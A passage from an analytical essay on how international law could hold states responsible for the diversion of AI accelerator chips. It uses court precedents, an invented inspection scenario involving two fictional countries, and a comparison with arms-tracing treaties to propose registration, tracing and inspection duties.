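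The United States could try to argue from the Corfu Channel ruling that China knowingly lets smugglers use its territory. It would then have to show that the smuggling violates a US right under international law. China already objects to the reach of American export law. A court would probably not accept that China has a duty to enforce a rule designed to keep chips away from China.

A transit country could take on such a duty by promising the United States to stop diversion. Evidence that now has little international importance might then matter a great deal. If the email to a Malaysian official in the Lui case is genuine and the official read it, it shows that the official knew of a diversion, but Malaysia would be in breach only if it had promised to act on such information.

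The American charges would also be weak evidence in an international court. In 2007 the court gave no weight to the inclusion of a charge in an indictment, because a charge is only one side's allegation. It treated the criminal tribunal's findings after a full trial as highly persuasive, and was willing to give some weight to the agreed facts behind a guilty plea. Hsu's and Sun's pleas could therefore help establish how the chips moved, but not what any government knew. Courts might also trust records from a country involved in the dispute less than those of an international tribunal.

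### 2,000 accelerators at an undeclared site

In this invented example, Norland and Sudland have joined an agreement that requires governments to register every accelerator, with its serial number, holder and address. Governments must also declare any site with more than 100 accelerators, supervise the holders, report losses, answer trace requests within 30 days and admit inspectors. Companies confirm their stock to their government once a year.

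Inspectors find 250 servers, each with eight accelerators, in a warehouse in Sudland. Sudland never declared the site. The inspectors read all 2,000 serial numbers electronically, then have 60 accelerators, chosen at random, sign a challenge. The signatures confirm that all 60 match their serial numbers, so it is unlikely that more than a few per cent of the 2,000 have false identities.

According to the registry, a cloud company in Norland has held all 2,000 for the past 14 months, and nobody has reported a transfer or loss. The company is therefore the last registered holder, though this doesn't prove that it sent the servers to Sudland. Norland now has to account for 2,000 specific objects, as Iran did for the Belarusian weapon sights.

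The inspectors then try to find out what Norland knew. When the company failed to submit its annual stock report, due two months ago, the regulator sent one reminder. More seriously, another government warned the regulator six months ago that the company was offering its servers for sale abroad. The regulator had the power to inspect the company but did not use it.

Sudland's customs records show that the servers arrived three months ago. Norland therefore had about three months beforehand in which it should have known of the risk and could have acted. Under the approach in the Bosnia case, it can't excuse itself by arguing that the company would have deceived its inspectors. If the servers had arrived eight months ago, the warning would have come too late for Norland to prevent the transfer, but Norland could still be at fault for failing to discover and report that the servers were gone.

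When the inspectors send a trace request, Norland replies that the company still has all the servers. The inspectors go to the registered address and find an empty hall. Norland then admits that it had only asked the company. The false reply is evidence of poor supervision, but it doesn't show that Norland lied, because a careless regulator could have sent it in good faith.

The inspectors can therefore find that Norland breached its duties to supervise the company and to report the loss, but not that Norland transferred the chips. The UN panel on Libya seems to have made a similar distinction when it blamed a trader, not the UAE, for a shipment of vehicles. If an email showed that a Norland minister had ordered the sale, the sale would be the state's own act under Article 4, and the finding would be far more serious.

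Sudland's case depends on who ran the warehouse and on how the agreement is worded. If the defence ministry ran it, the ministry's failure to declare the site is Sudland's failure. If a private company ran it and the agreement says that each state "shall ensure" that all such sites are declared, Sudland is in breach whether or not it knew about this one. If the duty instead covers only sites that a state knows about, the inspectors have to prove knowledge, as Britain had to in the Corfu Channel case.

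They would find this harder than Britain did. The site draws 3 to 4 megawatts, which a power company would notice, but a factory can use as much. The customs declaration described the servers as "computer parts", and they can't be seen from outside the warehouse. Sudland's ignorance is quite believable without better evidence, such as police guarding the building, a customs officer's photograph of the servers, or a minister's letter refusing earlier access.

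The stricter wording is much easier to enforce, but it makes a state answerable for every well-hidden warehouse. A reasonable compromise would be to excuse a state that declares a site and secures its chips within, say, 30 days of learning about the site. Sudland could then avoid a finding against it by cooperating.

### Duties that make a breach provable

Two agreements on conventional weapons contain some of the duties in this example, but neither covers AI chips. The 2005 International Tracing Instrument for small arms is only a political commitment. The Arms Trade Treaty, adopted in 2013, is legally binding on its parties. China is a party, but the United States signed the treaty without ratifying it.

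| Duty | International Tracing Instrument | Arms Trade Treaty | Duty needed in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Unique marking and national records, but no shared registry | National records of exports | Serial number, holder and address of every accelerator |
| Reporting a loss | No specific duty | Appropriate action on a diversion that a party detects, which may include alerting affected states | A fixed deadline for the holder and another for its government |
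| Keeping records | 30 years for manufacture; at least 20 for other records, such as imports and exports | At least 10 years | Manufacture, sales, repairs and disposal, for at least the chip's working life |
| Answering trace requests | A response, unless the state gives a permitted reason for refusing | No specific duty; cooperation where appropriate and feasible | A full answer by a fixed date, confidential if necessary |
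| Access | None | None | Visits to the registered address and to suspected undeclared sites |

Article 11 of the Arms Trade Treaty comes closest to imposing a duty of prevention. It requires every state party involved in a transfer to take measures against diversion, and exporting states to assess the risk beforehand. But the words "appropriate" and "feasible" in the article leave a careless government plenty of room to defend itself. In the example, inspectors could establish Norland's failures because the company's report had a due date and the regulator had received a specific warning.

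The Tracing Instrument lets a state delay, restrict or refuse an answer to a tracing request to protect confidential information or national security, though the state is supposed to give its reason. This exception does limited damage when a state is asked who bought a rifle in 1995, but it could defeat the whole arrangement for AI accelerators, because the chips that matter most may belong to an army or an intelligence service. A state could instead be allowed to give the answer only to inspectors, who would report whether the answer accounted for the chips without publishing the holder's name.

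Keeping records for decades matters less for chips than for guns. A gun can remain in use for half a century, but an accelerator is likely to be obsolete within ten years. Repair records are more important for chips than for rifles, because data centres replace faulty modules.

Proposals for AI agreements go further on location and access. A draft agreement published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, would require parties to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared facility under international monitoring. An international body would track new chips from the factory until they were installed, and parties could ask for inspections of suspected sites. The warehouse in Sudland, with 2,000 accelerators, would be far above that limit. The institute wants the agreement to prevent the development of superintelligence, and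 governments that don't share this aim may not accept such intrusive checks. They could still adopt the registration and tracing duties, which don't require agreement about how dangerous AI is.

An agreement should also set a standard of proof. In 2007 the court required "fully conclusive" evidence that a state had committed genocide, and a high level of certainty that it had failed to prevent genocide. Requiring as much for a late stock report would make little sense. The agreement could require inspectors to prove a missed deadline on the balance of probabilities, and keep the stricter standard for accusations that a government smuggled chips itself.

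### Whether silence should count against a state

If Norland had never answered the trace request, the Corfu Channel ruling would support drawing some conclusion from its silence. The court treated Albania's failure to protest or investigate as part of the evidence that it had known about the mines. Only Norland can question its regulator and search the company's offices, so if silence had no consequences, a guilty government would have good reason to say nothing.

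But the court didn't rely on this alone, and governments have many innocent reasons for not answering. They may have lost the records, have too few staff or regard the request as unfriendly. Most of the governments that ignored letters from the UN panel on Yemen were presumably not supplying weapons to the Houthis.

The 2007 judgment also shows that a court may infer little from a state's refusal to disclose evidence. Yugoslavia had blacked out parts of its Supreme Defence Council's documents, and Bosnia asked the court to demand the full text. The court refused. It noted Bosnia's suggestion that the court could draw its own conclusions, but still found that Bosnia hadn't proved that Yugoslavia controlled the killings. According to the International Court of Justice's summary of his dissent, Vice-President Al-Khasawneh argued that the court should have sought the documents, and that Serbia's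 refusal to disclose them should at least have led to a more liberal approach to evidence.

The court justified its decision partly by noting that Bosnia had extensive evidence from the criminal tribunal. An investigator who wants to know about chips in a guarded foreign building will usually have nothing comparable, and is in a position more like Britain's in 1946. This is a good argument for inferring more from a state's silence about chips than the court allowed in 2007.

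A government's silence is stronger evidence of complicity when innocent governments rarely ignore requests. Suppose inspectors think there is a 30 per cent chance that Norland's government was complicit, that complicit governments ignore 80 per cent of requests, and that innocent ones ignore 40 per cent. Silence then raises the chance of complicity to 46 per cent (0.24 ÷ 0.52). If a clear deadline, a reminder and technical help reduced the share of requests that innocent governments ignore to 5 per cent, silence would raise the chance of complicity to 87 per cent (0.24 ÷ 0.275).

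Even 87 per cent is far below what the court would require for a grave accusation. Complicit governments would also adapt by sending false answers. False answers would still help inspectors, who can check them, as they did when Norland claimed that the servers were still at their registered address.

The agreement could therefore treat a failure to answer as a breach in itself, without taking it as proof that the government moved the chips. After 30 days without an answer, inspectors would have the right to visit the registered address. If the government refused them entry, the other parties could stop supplying it with accelerators until it let the inspectors in. They could do this without first deciding whether Norland's government was complicit or merely disorganised.
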